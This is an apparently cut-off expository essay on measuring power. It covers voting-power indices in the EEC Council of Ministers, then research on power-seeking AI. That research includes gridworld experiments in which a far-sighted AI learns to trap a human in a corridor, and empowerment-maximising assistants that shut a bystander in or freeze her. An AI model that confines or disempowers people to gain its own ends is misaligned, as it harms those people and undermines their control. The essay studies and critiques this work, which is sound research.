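If both hunt stag, Bob gives Alice 4 when he could have left her with 0, so he scores 1. If she hunts stag and he hunts hare, he scores 0. If Alice hunts hare, she gets 3 whatever he does, and the score is undefined. On this measure, Bob can be perfectly aligned with Alice in matching pennies if he loses on purpose. Players with opposed payoffs act as opponents only if each of them tries to win. But because the measure depends on the players' strategies, one has to know how they will play before using it.

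To avoid relying on equilibria, Stavrianos's post on IMPACT starts from any set of strategies and measures how much each player's action shifts the expected value of some outcome. If several people toss coins and the outcome is the number of heads, each person's coin makes a difference of 1. If they win only when the number of heads is odd, no single coin changes the chance of winning from one half, although the coins together determine the result. Stavrianos proves that the variances of the separate impacts add up to no more than the variance of the outcome, which limits the players' total impact. He conjectures that this limit also restricts changes in POWER, but does not prove it.

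## Voting power in the Council of the European Economic Community

A player's POWER in a game often depends on which equilibrium the players reach. Studies of voting power avoid this problem by treating every combination of votes as equally likely and counting how often one voter could change the result. Lionel Penrose did this in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf independently did much the same in 1965. The game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed an index with a different rationale in 1954. *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) describes how researchers repeatedly reinvented these ideas and confused a voter's influence with the value of a player in a bargaining game.

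A standard example is the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. The Council had six member states in 1958, few enough to work out each state's voting power by hand.

### Winning coalitions and swings

In a simple voting game, each voter votes yes or no on a bill, and a rule determines whether it passes. The bill must pass if everyone votes yes and fail if everyone votes no, and additional yes votes must never make a passing bill fail. A winning coalition is a set of voters whose yes votes are enough to pass the bill, whether or not they agreed to vote together. In a weighted game, each voter has a certain number of votes, and a bill passes if the yes votes reach a quota.

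A voter has a swing in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without that voter. With n voters, the others can vote in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, and the absolute Banzhaf measure of voter i is

ψᵢ = (number of i's swings) / 2ⁿ⁻¹.

ψᵢ is the probability that the result depends on voter i if all the others vote by tossing a coin. These probabilities need not add up to 1. The normalised Banzhaf index divides each one by their sum, so that the voters' shares add up to 1.

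Penrose started instead from a voter's success, the probability r that the result goes the way they vote. Even a voter who never makes a difference is on the winning side half the time, so Penrose corrected for luck by using 2r − 1, which equals ψ. Like POWER, r averages over possible goals. It equals the POWER of a voter who is equally likely to want the bill passed or defeated, if getting the desired result is worth 1 and the others vote at random.

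The Shapley–Shubik index weights coalitions differently. It is the probability that a given voter's arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one when voters join one at a time in random order. Exactly one voter's arrival does this in each order, so the probabilities for all voters add up to 1.

### The Council in 1958

Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. According to CVCE's *Evolution of qualified majority voting in the Council*, a table of the rules since 1958, a qualified majority was 12 of the 17 votes.

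The three large states had 12 votes between them, so they could win alone or with any combination of the three smaller states, which makes eight winning coalitions. Two large states had eight votes between them and needed both Belgium and the Netherlands to win, with or without Luxembourg. There are three ways to choose the two large states, so this adds six coalitions.

France has a swing in six of the eight coalitions that contain all three large states. The other two also include Belgium and the Netherlands, so they would win without France. France also has a swing in all four winning coalitions that pair it with only one other large state, for a total of 10. Belgium has a swing in each of the six winning coalitions with only two large states. Luxembourg has no swings, because its single vote would matter only if the other states' yes votes came to exactly 11, and each of those states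 had an even number of votes.

| Member | Votes | Swings | Absolute Banzhaf | Normalised Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy (each) | 4 | 10 | 0.3125 | 0.238 | 0.233 |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 6 | 0.1875 | 0.143 | 0.150 |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The absolute measure can also be interpreted as a price, an idea that *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover 2003) credits to Peter Morriss. Suppose a company would gain £1 million if a bill passed and lose £1 million if it failed, and it knows the voting rule but nothing about what the ministers want. Buying control of a state's vote would raise the company's expected payoff by ψ million pounds, so it should pay up to £312,500 for France's vote, £187,500 for Belgium's and nothing for Luxembourg's.

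This particular rule was the only one under which Luxembourg had a vote but no power. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) points out that the rule applied when the treaty required the Council to act on a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive. Otherwise, a qualified majority also had to include at least four of the six states. The three large states then needed one more supporter, which could be Luxembourg, so Luxembourg had one swing and a measure of 1/32. Compared with the simpler rule, each large state had one fewer swing and each smaller state had one more. Every state also had a veto until the end of 1965.

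### Enlargement in 1973 and 1981

In 1973 the United Kingdom, Denmark and Ireland joined. The four large states now had ten votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands five, Denmark and Ireland three, and Luxembourg two. The CVCE table gives the quota as 41 of 58 votes. Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from 5.9% to 3.4%.

Luxembourg's two votes mattered if the other eight members cast 39 or 40 yes votes. They could not reach 39, but they could reach 40 in five ways. Either the four large states voted yes and the rest voted no, or any three of the large states voted yes with only Belgium and the Netherlands. The other eight members could vote in 256 ways, so Luxembourg's absolute measure rose from 0 to 5/256, or about 0.02.

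In *Power and size*, Brams and Affuso (1976) called this kind of effect the paradox of new members and found real cases in the Council and the US Electoral College. The absolute measures below come from Felsenthal and Machover.

| Member | 1958 | 1973 | 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy (each) | 0.3125 | 0.2070 | 0.1953 |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 0.1875 | 0.1133 | 0.1016 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 0.0195 | 0.0508 |
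| United Kingdom | – | 0.2070 | 0.1953 |
| Denmark, Ireland (each) | – | 0.0820 | 0.0508 |
| Greece | – | – | 0.1016 |

The 1973 case does not fully isolate the effect of adding members, because the original members' votes changed too. France went from four votes to ten, but Luxembourg only from one to two. In 1981 Greece joined with five votes and the other members kept theirs, although the quota rose to 45 of 63. Luxembourg's measured power more than doubled, and with two votes it had as much power as Denmark or Ireland with three. Felsenthal and Machover attribute Luxembourg's gains mostly to blunders in allocating weights.

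In both enlargements, all the other existing members lost power by the absolute measure, but Luxembourg's gain did not depend on their loss. Suppose a seventh state had joined the 1958 Council with one vote, and the quota had stayed at 12. Two large states and either Belgium or the Netherlands would have had ten votes, and Luxembourg and the newcomer could together have supplied the last two. Luxembourg's measure would have risen from 0 to 6/64, or about 0.094. Belgium's would have stayed at 0.1875, and France's would have risen from 0.3125 to about 0.344 because the quota would have been a smaller share of the total. Luxembourg's gain would count as growth, at least if we compare the members' power with what they had before.

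### When shares have to add up to one

On the normalised index, that same enlargement would reduce France's share from 0.238 to 0.216. The opposite happened to Ireland when Spain and Portugal joined in 1986. Its share rose from 0.041 to 0.046, although its absolute measure fell slightly, from 0.0508 to 0.0498. For this reason, Felsenthal and Machover use the normalised index only to compare voters under the same rule.

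When three equal voters decide by majority, each is decisive if the other two disagree, which happens in two of the four ways those two can vote. If the rule requires unanimity, a voter is decisive only when the other two both vote yes, which is one of the four. Moving from majority to unanimity therefore cuts each voter's absolute measure of power from 0.5 to 0.25 but leaves each voter's share at one third.

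Any power index whose values always add up to 1 makes power zero-sum by construction, as Kokotajlo's proposed share of total POWER would. The total is fixed only because each player's score is divided by the sum of all scores, whereas the constant-sum theorem for POWER derives its fixed total from an assumption about the players' payoffs.

A bloc of small states in the 1958 Council shows how much this choice matters. Because Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg (the Benelux countries) had long cooperated economically, *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* models them as agreeing on a position by majority and then casting their five votes together. Two large states then need the support of any two Benelux countries, whereas without the bloc they would need both Belgium and the Netherlands.

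| Member | Absolute Banzhaf, no bloc | Absolute Banzhaf, with bloc | Shapley–Shubik, no bloc | Shapley–Shubik, with bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy (each) | 0.3125 | 0.375 | 0.233 | 0.233 |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.150 | 0.100 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.100 |

The agreement increases Luxembourg's power on the absolute Banzhaf measure without reducing that of Belgium or the Netherlands. The large states also gain, because they can now win with more combinations of allies. On the Shapley–Shubik index, Luxembourg's entire gain comes from Belgium and the Netherlands, so the agreement looks like a transfer of power rather than growth.

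The absolute measures of a group's members do not add up to the group's power. In 1958 the measures of France, Germany and Belgium summed to 0.8125, but if the three had formed a bloc with ten votes, it would have been decisive with a probability of 0.75. Each state's measure assumes that the others vote independently, so adding the measures counts some situations more than once.

### The power to act and the power to prevent action

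In a 1971 paper, the sociologist James Coleman defined the power of a collectivity to act (A) as the proportion of all possible combinations of votes in which a bill passes. With three equal voters, A is 4/8 under majority rule and 1/8 under unanimity. Parsons had argued that a political system as a whole could have more or less power, and Coleman's measure quantifies one narrow version of this idea.

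Coleman also divided each voter's power in two. A voter's power to prevent action is the probability that the voter could have stopped a bill, given that it passed. The power to initiate action is the probability that the voter could have got a bill through, given that it failed. Felsenthal and Machover give formulas for both:

power to prevent = ψ / 2A,  power to initiate = ψ / 2(1 − A).

For three equal voters, the results are as follows.

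| Measure | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| The group's power to act | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Each voter's absolute Banzhaf measure | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Each voter's power to prevent action | 0.5 | 1 |
| Each voter's power to initiate action | 0.5 | 0.143 |

Whether unanimity reduces a voter's power depends on her goals. Unanimity gives more power to a voter who mostly wants to keep existing laws, because no new law can pass without her consent, and less to one who wants new laws. The absolute Banzhaf measure falls under unanimity because it is calculated as if a voter were equally likely to want a bill passed or defeated.

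By the same formulas, the Council's enlargement from six members to nine in 1973 made it harder for France to get bills passed, but little easier for other states to override France. The share of possible vote combinations that passed a bill, A, fell from 14 of 64 (about 0.22) to 75 of 512 (about 0.15). France's power to initiate action fell from 0.2 to about 0.12, while its power to prevent action hardly changed, falling from 0.714 to 0.707.

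### Influence or a share of a prize

Coleman also disputed what Shapley and Shubik were measuring. Their index treats a vote as a game in which the winners receive a fixed prize and divide it among themselves by a deal made beforehand, and it defines a voter's power as the share that voter can expect. Coleman objected that a collective body is usually deciding whether to take some action, and that the winners cannot divide the consequences of the action as they like. He allowed exceptions, such as a party convention whose nominee will have favours to hand out.

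Felsenthal and Machover call these two notions I-power, which is influence over whether a bill passes, and P-power, which is an expected share of a prize. I-power assumes that voters care about policy and that the result affects all of them, however they voted. P-power assumes that voters want to be among the winners and can make binding deals, which would be impossible to enforce in a secret ballot. I-power is the better fit for a tariff that applies to all six states, and P-power for a fund that a majority can divide among its own members.

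This distinction explains why a fixed total suits P-power but not I-power. P-power is an expected share of a prize, so if the prize is fixed, P-power is relative and has no absolute amount to measure. Three equal voters, for example, can each expect a third of the prize under either majority or unanimity. I-power is a probability, so it can rise or fall for all voters at once. Dividing each voter's I-power by the total forces the results to add up to a fixed sum, so it is a mistake to treat that sum as a discovery about politics.

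Some existing members may favour enlargement even when the budget to be divided is fixed. In *The Paradox of New Members in the EU Council of Ministers*, Montero (2010) models bargaining over such a budget and finds that the paradox of new members still occurs, and that a majority of members would have favoured the 1981 enlargement. Since the newcomer's share cannot be negative, any existing member's gain must come from other existing members.

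Another problem with the Shapley–Shubik index is that nobody has a convincing general theory of how three or more players will bargain. Shapley avoided needing one by listing conditions that any reasonable theory should satisfy and proving that only one formula satisfies them all. Felsenthal and Machover doubt that those conditions are the only reasonable ones, and they suggest that researchers may have to give up the index as a measure of voting power. They also cite Dennis Leech's study of companies with a few large shareholders and very many small ones, in which the Banzhaf index matched expert judgements of the large shareholders' power much better than the Shapley–Shubik index did. The study is useful evidence about companies, but it does not show which index would suit a body that actually divides up a budget.

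### Should voters' preferences count?

The absolute measure treats each state's vote as an independent coin toss, which is not how ministers vote. If Germany, France and Italy had agreed about every bill in 1958, their 12 votes would have passed any bill they supported, and the other states' five votes could never have passed one they opposed. Belgium would never have been decisive, but its absolute measure would still have been 0.1875.

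*Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union* (1999), by Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis, objects that power indices either ignore policy preferences or include them in ways that give unstable and misleading results, and that they cannot represent who controls the agenda. Felsenthal and Machover reply that the measures are mainly for designing and assessing voting rules. In 1995 the treaties gave the four largest states ten votes each. This gave them equal power under the rule, though nobody thought they would have equal influence in practice, much as equality before the law gives people equal rights but not equal success. Felsenthal and Machover add that nobody can predict which states will agree with each other decades later.

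In *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, Braham and Holler (2005) make the stronger claim that power, which they define as "the ability to affect outcomes", belongs only to the game form. The game form is the set of rules that link the players' actions to outcomes. Adding the players' preferences turns it into a game, but on this view cannot change anyone's power. In the example, Belgium keeps its ability to change results but never has an occasion to use it.

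This view is partly meant to keep power separate from success. Braham (2004), in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, gives the example of a slave whose wishes always match his master's. The slave always gets what he wants but may be powerless. An index that scored people higher for liking the outcome would make him look powerful.

Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, agree that liking an outcome is not the same as having power. They want to include preferences because what one player can bring about depends on what the others will do, and this depends on their preferences and on what they believe about the player's own. A dictator with oil money may be unable to buy chemicals or engineering parts if the sellers suspect that he wants them for weapons, so his apparent goals reduce what he can do with his money. Napel and Widgrén would therefore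 give no weight to situations that could never arise if everyone acted strategically, which means that Belgium would have no power if the large states were certain always to agree.

This reply is convincing about actual ability. If nobody will sell to the dictator, his options are much the same whether the reason is a law or a suspicion. Napel and Widgrén also criticise Braham and Holler for allowing a phobia of lifts, but not a strong preference for the stairs, to change the game form, although both may keep a person out of the lift. They quote David Hume, who did not think he was in the power of an enemy who passed him with a sword, because fear of the magistrate restrained the man as well as chains would.

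If a measure of power included preferences, however, Belgium's power would rise or fall whenever an election in Germany changed how often the large states agreed, even if the treaty stayed the same. Anyone comparing two voting rules would then have to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of who was in office, which is easier with a measure that leaves preferences out.

It can be hard to tell the Council's rules from its members' preferences. France boycotted the Council's meetings in 1965, and in 1966 Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, chaired talks to resolve the crisis. He proposed that when a decision would harm a state's vital interests, the members should keep negotiating until they found a compromise acceptable to all. This gave every state an informal veto. If we count the veto as a rule and apply it to every bill, each of the six states has an absolute measure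 of 1/32, or about 0.03, so Luxembourg's measure rises from 0 and France's falls from 0.3125. If the veto was only a shared reluctance to outvote a partner, it was a preference, and a measure that ignores preferences still gives Luxembourg no power on the Commission's proposals.

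## A human and an AI agent on a grid

In a game with several equilibria, a player's POWER can depend on which equilibrium the players reach. Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022) avoid this problem in *Instrumental convergence*, the last of three linked posts from the company Gladstone AI, by making the players learn in turn. A human agent learns first, and an AI agent then learns to do as well as it can while the human's behavior stays fixed. They found that situations that gave one agent a lot of POWER tended to give the other little, even when the agents' goals were unrelated. They call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

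### Learning in turn

The agents move around a gridworld, a small board of cells. At each step, both agents simultaneously either stay put or move to a neighbouring cell. A joint state records where both of them are, and each agent's reward function gives a number to every joint state. The experiment has four steps:

1. Draw a pair of reward functions, one for each agent. The distribution they come from determines how far the agents' goals agree.
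2. Train the human on its reward function while the AI moves at random. This represents a world in which nobody has built the AI yet.
3. Freeze the human's policy and train the AI on its own reward function against that policy.
4. Let both agents follow their policies from every joint state, and average the results over many pairs of reward functions.

Harris and Suo calculate each agent's POWER with the single-agent formula, but replace the optimal value with the total discounted reward the agent gets starting from a joint state when both agents follow their policies. They average over pairs of reward functions.

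In each round of training, one agent's policy is fixed, so the other faces an ordinary Markov decision process. This process has only one optimal value, even if several policies achieve it, so there is no need to choose between equilibria.

But the two POWERs now measure different things. The AI's policy is a best response to the human's, so its POWER measures how well it could do, as in the single-agent theorems. The human's policy was a best response to an AI that moved at random, and usually isn't a best response to the AI after it has learned. The human's POWER therefore measures how well the human does with the old policy, and the human may be able to do better by adapting.

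Harris and Suo justify this by comparing speeds of learning. Humans learn so much faster than evolution that nature seems fixed to them, and humans might seem fixed to a powerful AI for the same reason. Harris and Suo accept that the model suits an AI far ahead of people better than one roughly equal to them. The model also gives the AI perfect knowledge of the human's policy, so it is of little use for understanding agents that are unsure what the other will do.

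### Nine cells

The first two-agent experiments used a 3×3 grid. The agents could share a cell and pass through each other, so there were 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. Each reward was a uniform draw between 0 and 1. Harris and Suo calculated each agent's POWER at every joint state, then the correlation between the two sets of values. A correlation of 1 means the agents' POWER rises and falls together in exact proportion, and a negative correlation means one agent's POWER tends to be high where the other's is low.

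When the agents had identical reward functions, the correlation was necessarily 1, because they always received the same reward at the same time. The human had slightly more POWER when it was in a corner and the AI was in the centre (0.9206) than when their positions were reversed (0.9139). Only the AI had learned to respond to the other agent, so its freedom of movement was worth more to both of them than the human's.

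When the agents' reward functions were independent, the correlation was about −0.5. The human had the most POWER when it was in the centre and the AI was in a corner. The AI also had more POWER in the centre, but the human's position had almost no effect on the AI's POWER.

To study cases in between, Harris and Suo mixed the two distributions. With a goal correlation of 0.2, for instance, the agents have a 20% chance of sharing the same reward function and an 80% chance of having independent ones. The correlation between the agents' POWERs reached zero at a goal correlation of roughly 0.2, and Harris and Suo conclude that avoiding instrumental misalignment takes some deliberate effort to align the AI's goals.

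A goal correlation of 0.2 here means that the AI has either exactly the human's goals or unrelated ones, not that it shares a fifth of the human's values. An AI that agreed weakly with the human about everything could have the same goal correlation but a different POWER correlation. Harris and Suo say that the curve depends strongly on how they mixed the distributions. Their method also leaves out opposed goals. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) points out that, in methods of this kind, mixing with non-negative weights may never produce a negative correlation between goals.

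### The maze

The next experiments used a maze of 31 cells with corridors, junctions and dead ends, and kept the agents' goals independent. Harris and Suo varied how far ahead the agents looked and whether they could share a cell.

| Discount factor γ | POWER correlation if agents can share a cell | POWER correlation if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

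With γ at 0.1, the agents give little weight to rewards beyond the next step. If they can share a cell, the human has less POWER when the AI is at a junction, where the AI has more places to go. In one pair of joint states with the human in the same cell, the human's POWER is 0.680 when the AI is in the corridor cell next to the human and 0.653 when the AI is at a junction.

This order reverses when the agents cannot share a cell, because an AI in the next cell now blocks the human's way. The human's POWER is 0.640 with the AI next to it and 0.651 with the AI at the junction. The AI also has less POWER when the human is next to it, and this shared interest in staying apart makes the correlation less negative.

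With γ at 0.99, the same rule makes the correlation more negative. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner, and an AI that reaches the corridor's mouth can shut the human in. The AI's POWER is highest when the human is in one of two vulnerable cells in the corridor and the AI is two steps from being able to block the exit. The human's POWER is much lower in those two cells.

The AI has more POWER when it can block the corridor than when it is already blocking it, because blocking it limits the AI's own movement. Whether the AI shuts the human in depends on its reward function.

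Signs of this blocking option appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9, which surprised Harris and Suo. Patience plausibly matters because the AI has to spend time getting into position before it benefits. A reward ten steps away keeps practically none of its value when γ is 0.1, about 35% when γ is 0.9, and about 90% when γ is 0.99.

### Why unrelated goals gave a negative correlation

The two agents get in each other's way, even though their goals are unrelated and they can walk straight through each other, because Harris and Suo drew a separate random reward for every joint state. Each agent's reward therefore depended on where the other one stood. For example, the human might get a reward of 0.9 for being in the top left cell while the AI was in the centre, but 0.1 for being in the same cell after the AI had moved one step. Harris and Suo acknowledge in a footnote that whenever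 the AI moves, the human faces a completely different set of rewards.

A smaller example, not from the paper, shows how this produces a negative correlation. Suppose the agents are in a corridor of three cells, can pass through each other, and look only one step ahead. An agent at either end has two options, and an agent in the middle has three.

The AI knows where the human will go next, so it can choose the best of n independent rewards, where n is two at an end and three in the middle. Its POWER is n/(n + 1), which is 0.667 at an end and 0.75 in the middle, wherever the human is. The human learned its policy while the AI moved at random, so it can only choose the cell with the best average reward over the places where the AI might go. An average of three draws varies less than an average of two, so the human has less to gain from choosing well when the AI is in the middle.

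| Human's cell | AI's cell | Number of joint states | AI's POWER | Human's POWER if it cares about both positions | Human's POWER if it cares only about its own cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | End | 4 | 0.667 | 0.617 | 0.667 |
| End | Middle | 2 | 0.750 | 0.595 | 0.667 |
| Middle | End | 2 | 0.667 | 0.675 | 0.750 |
| Middle | Middle | 1 | 0.750 | 0.642 | 0.750 |

If the human cares about both positions, the correlation over the nine joint states is about −0.42, fairly close to the figures for the larger grids.

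The AI's goals here are unrelated to the human's, so when it goes to its own favourite cell, it is no more likely to make things worse for the human than if it had moved at random. In every row, the human's POWER is the same as if the AI had learned nothing. The human does worse when the AI is in the middle only because the AI can reach more cells from there. With a longer horizon, the AI's learning can change the human's POWER, because the human's policy is suited to an AI that moves at random, and the AI no longer does so once it has learned.

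Now suppose each agent cares only about its own cell, and they can still pass through each other. The human's POWER then depends only on the human's cell h, and the AI's only on the AI's cell a. Call them P(h) and Q(a). Every h occurs once with every a, so over all joint states

average of P(h) × Q(a) = (average of P) × (average of Q).

The covariance is the left side minus the right side, so both it and the correlation are zero. In the table, the AI's POWER is 0.667 in two thirds of the joint states, whether the human is at an end or in the middle. The same proof applies to the 81 joint states of the 3×3 grid and the 961 of the maze.

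The agents' goals do not have to be independent for the correlation between their POWERs to be zero. If both agents want to be in the same cell, they can both go there. *The Axiom of Consent* makes a similar point about a control experiment in which each agent moves its own copy of the environment, so correlating the agents' targets does not change the problem either has to solve.

The proof fails if the agents cannot share a cell. Excluding the joint states where they overlap gives a slightly negative correlation, because when one agent has the best cell, the other must be somewhere else. In a maze of 31 cells, this effect alone would give a correlation of −1/30, or about −0.03, much weaker than the −0.45 in the experiments. The agents would also obstruct each other, which would affect the correlation by an amount that depends on the maze and their patience.

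*Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed MARL* (2026) separates these two kinds of influence in a cooperative grid task. Only a shared reward links the agents when they can occupy the same cell. When they cannot, each agent's possible moves also depend on the other, and the two cannot cross a narrow corridor at the same time. In Harris and Suo's first experiments, the agents did not interact physically but were already strongly linked through their rewards.

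Some real goals resemble these rewards. Someone who wants a house built cares about the whole arrangement of the building site, including what other people have done to it, and Harris and Suo had goals like this in mind. But few goals depend on another agent's exact position as much as on one's own. The results support a narrower claim than "misalignment by default" suggests. Agents with unrelated goals tend to have opposed interests in how a small world is arranged when those goals concern its whole state, but not necessarily when they concern separate parts of it.

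The phrase "by default" also appears in publicity for the work. Towards Data Science's podcast interview with Harris, *New Research*, is subtitled "Advanced AI may tend to seek power by default". The host, Jeremie Harris, is another co-founder of Gladstone.

### Correlation and incentive

Harris and Suo describe the interactions between agents with independent goals as "quite consistently competitive", meaning that the agents' POWERs tend to be negatively correlated. In ordinary speech, "competitive" also implies that the agents have some reason to hold each other back, which a negative correlation does not establish.

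When the agents could share a cell, the AI's POWER barely depended on where the human was, so the AI had little reason to drive the human out of the centre or trap it in a corner. But the AI had good reason to go to the centre itself, which lowered the human's POWER. This move is not growth, because the human ends up with less, and it is not really seizure, because the AI would have gained just as much if the human had lost nothing.

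The human had more reason to restrict the AI than the AI had to restrict the human. In the three-cell example, moving the AI from the middle to an end raises the human's POWER by 0.02 or 0.03, while moving the human does not raise the AI's. But the human in these experiments could not act on this reason, because it had finished learning before the AI began.

The corridor in the maze changed the AI's incentives. A far-sighted AI that could not share a cell with the human had more POWER when it could trap the human. Blocking a corridor to confine the human counts as seizure if the AI does so to get more of what it wants.

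Trapping the human might help the AI because the AI's rewards depend on both positions. The AI can stay in its favourite joint state only if the human stays put too. An AI that cared only about its own cell would gain much less from trapping the human, though it might still benefit from keeping the human out of its way.

The correlations do not show this difference in incentives. The most negative correlation in the maze, −0.54, comes from short-sighted agents that could share a cell, even though the AI had almost nothing to gain from restricting the human. When agents cannot share a cell, the correlation is −0.45 for both discount factors. For short-sighted agents, this partly reflects a shared interest in keeping apart, while for far-sighted agents it partly reflects the AI's interest in trapping the human. To predict whether an AI will restrict people, we need to know how its POWER changes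 when their situation changes and its own stays the same.

A positive correlation can be misleading too. Harris and Suo give the example of two friends playing Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things. The friends may benefit from each other's buildings, so on the whole their POWER rises and falls together. But if one mines a block of gold, the other can't have it.

We also can't tell from the correlations whether the AI disempowers the human, because they only compare joint states in a world that contains a trained AI. The correlation could be negative even if the human had more POWER in every one of those states than it would have had alone.

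### Caveats and later work

Harris and Suo call their results existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, and say they had room to describe only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran. They think instrumental misalignment by default is fairly robust but say they could be wrong, and they would like others to look for settings where it does not occur. They also point out that real rewards are sparser than uniform draws and often follow power laws, in which a few outcomes matter far more than the rest.

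Their measure of how far goals agree also has a weakness. Two reward functions can correlate strongly overall even if the AI's favourite outcome is one of the human's worst. A capable AI would pursue that outcome, so they do not recommend the measure for real applications.

Another caveat is that Harris and Suo always had the AI move at random while the human was learning. Early tests suggested that this choice affects the results fairly strongly. A human that learned alongside a predictable AI was usually easier for the trained AI to exploit.

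Gladstone released the code as a free toolkit called POWERplay, which can reproduce every figure in the three posts. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, credits it with making the incentive to seek power measurable and reproducible in small gridworlds, including ones with several agents. But Clark did not rerun the experiments, and no independent group seems to have published a replication. A first test of the explanation above could be to make each agent's reward depend only on its own cell.

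The closest later experiment, in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026), uses a different measure. Two simulated pendulums joined by a tendon each try to maximise their own empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's actions determine its future states. Empowerment needs no distribution of goals, so the result cannot depend on how the experimenters sampled the rewards. Each agent treats the other's actions as noise that interferes with its own control, and Shah and colleagues calculate both agents' empowerment at a Nash equilibrium.

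An agent that was stronger than the other came to dominate, while agents of similar strength cooperated. This does not confirm or refute the gridworld results, but it suggests testing whether a smaller advantage would lead to less conflict. Harris and Suo could not test this because the AI in their method always learns last and has exact information about what the human will do.

An agent can reduce someone's power without having goals that conflict with theirs. In the gridworld of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), a person's reward depends only on reaching a goal cell, yet an assistant that tries to increase one person's empowerment can reduce a bystander's.

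## Assistants that help one person and disempower another

Most research on AI assistants assumes that an assistant has to work out what a person wants before it can help. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, suggested skipping this step. Their assistants try to increase a person's ability to affect the environment, measured by empowerment, and leave the choice of goal to the person. The idea works fairly well for one person alone, but problems arise when someone else shares the environment.

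### Control in bits

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) sought one measure to explain why sugar is good for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person. They proposed that each gives its owner more options. To measure those options, they treat an agent's actions as a message sent to its own future sensors and ask how much of the message arrives. They do this instead of counting the available actions because different actions can have the same result, and one action can have different results on different occasions.

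Mutual information is the average amount that the later state reveals about the action:

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [ p(s|a) / p(s) ],

where a is an action or a sequence of actions, s is the state the agent senses some steps later, and the sum runs over all pairs of a and s. Empowerment is the highest value of I(A; S) that any way of choosing actions could produce.

| Where an agent's four actions lead | Empowerment |
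|---|---|
| To four different states | 2 bits |
| Two to one state and two to another | 1 bit |
| All to the same state | 0 bits |
| Each to any of four states, with equal probability | 0 bits |

If the agent picks among four actions at random, an observer needs two yes-or-no questions to find out which one it took. When each action leads to a different state, seeing the state answers both questions, which gives 2 bits. When all four lead to the same state, seeing it answers neither. The agent in the last row could end up in any of four states, but it can't control which.

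To calculate empowerment, someone has to decide which states count as different. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, turning a page with the left or right hand has the same result if only the visible page matters, but different results if the feeling in one's hands matters too.

The maximum in the definition makes empowerment a measure of what an agent could do. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) drops the maximum, calculates the mutual information from how the person and the assistant actually behave, and calls the result effective empowerment. This is easier to estimate because it requires only records of real behaviour, but it can make someone who has settled on a choice look powerless. A person with four doors who always takes the north one has 2 bits of empowerment but no effective empowerment, because her choice is completely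 predictable. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) notes that effective empowerment is zero for anyone who pursues a known goal deterministically.

### A user, a bystander and some boxes

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, added a second person. In their test suite, Disempower-Grid, a user, a bystander and an assistant share a small grid with walls and movable boxes. The two people are simulated, and each earns a reward for reaching a goal, whatever happens to the other. The assistant is not given either goal. Its training rewards it for increasing the user's empowerment, regardless of the bystander's.

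Yang and colleagues estimate a person's empowerment by simulating each of her possible moves, letting everyone move at random for some steps afterwards, and recording where she ends up. This estimate treats each move as equally likely, so it drops the maximum, as effective empowerment does. Effective empowerment, however, uses her real behaviour.

In the main example, the user starts trapped in a corner, with less empowerment than the bystander. As the assistant learns to help the user, it pushes a box aside, trapping the bystander in a hallway. The user would have gained just as much if the assistant had only stepped out of the way. The assistant could pull the box back afterwards, but it never does, because its training doesn't reward it for doing so.

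Yang and colleagues tested assistants with different abilities, each in its own example grid. In every grid, they trained the assistant on four objectives that don't depend on the user's goal, and the bystander lost empowerment under all four.

| What the assistant can do | What happened |
|---|---|
| Walk around, push and pull boxes next to it | It shut the bystander in the hallway and left the box there |
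| Walk around and push boxes, but not pull them | The user gained less, and the bystander lost about as much |
| Move any box without being on the grid itself | The bystander lost empowerment, though the assistant could not stand in her way |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for four steps | The assistant froze the bystander more and more often as training went on |

They then made 110 versions of the first grid by moving the goal and a key that a person must collect before reaching it. In 106 of them, the user gained empowerment and the bystander lost it. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, which prevented the assistant from pushing the box across. The bystander lost empowerment even when she and the user had different goals, so Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to the shared space rather than to conflicting goals.

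The revised version, written with Zhang and retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tests a wider range of automatically generated grids. Disempowerment occurred in 27% to 96% of them, depending strongly on the assistant's objective and abilities. The grid generator puts boxes around the user and discards any layout in which the bystander cannot reach her goal at the start, so every grid has a user who needs help and a bystander with something to lose. The rates therefore don't estimate how often the problem would arise in a home or a hospital.

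### Losses compared with a reference assistant

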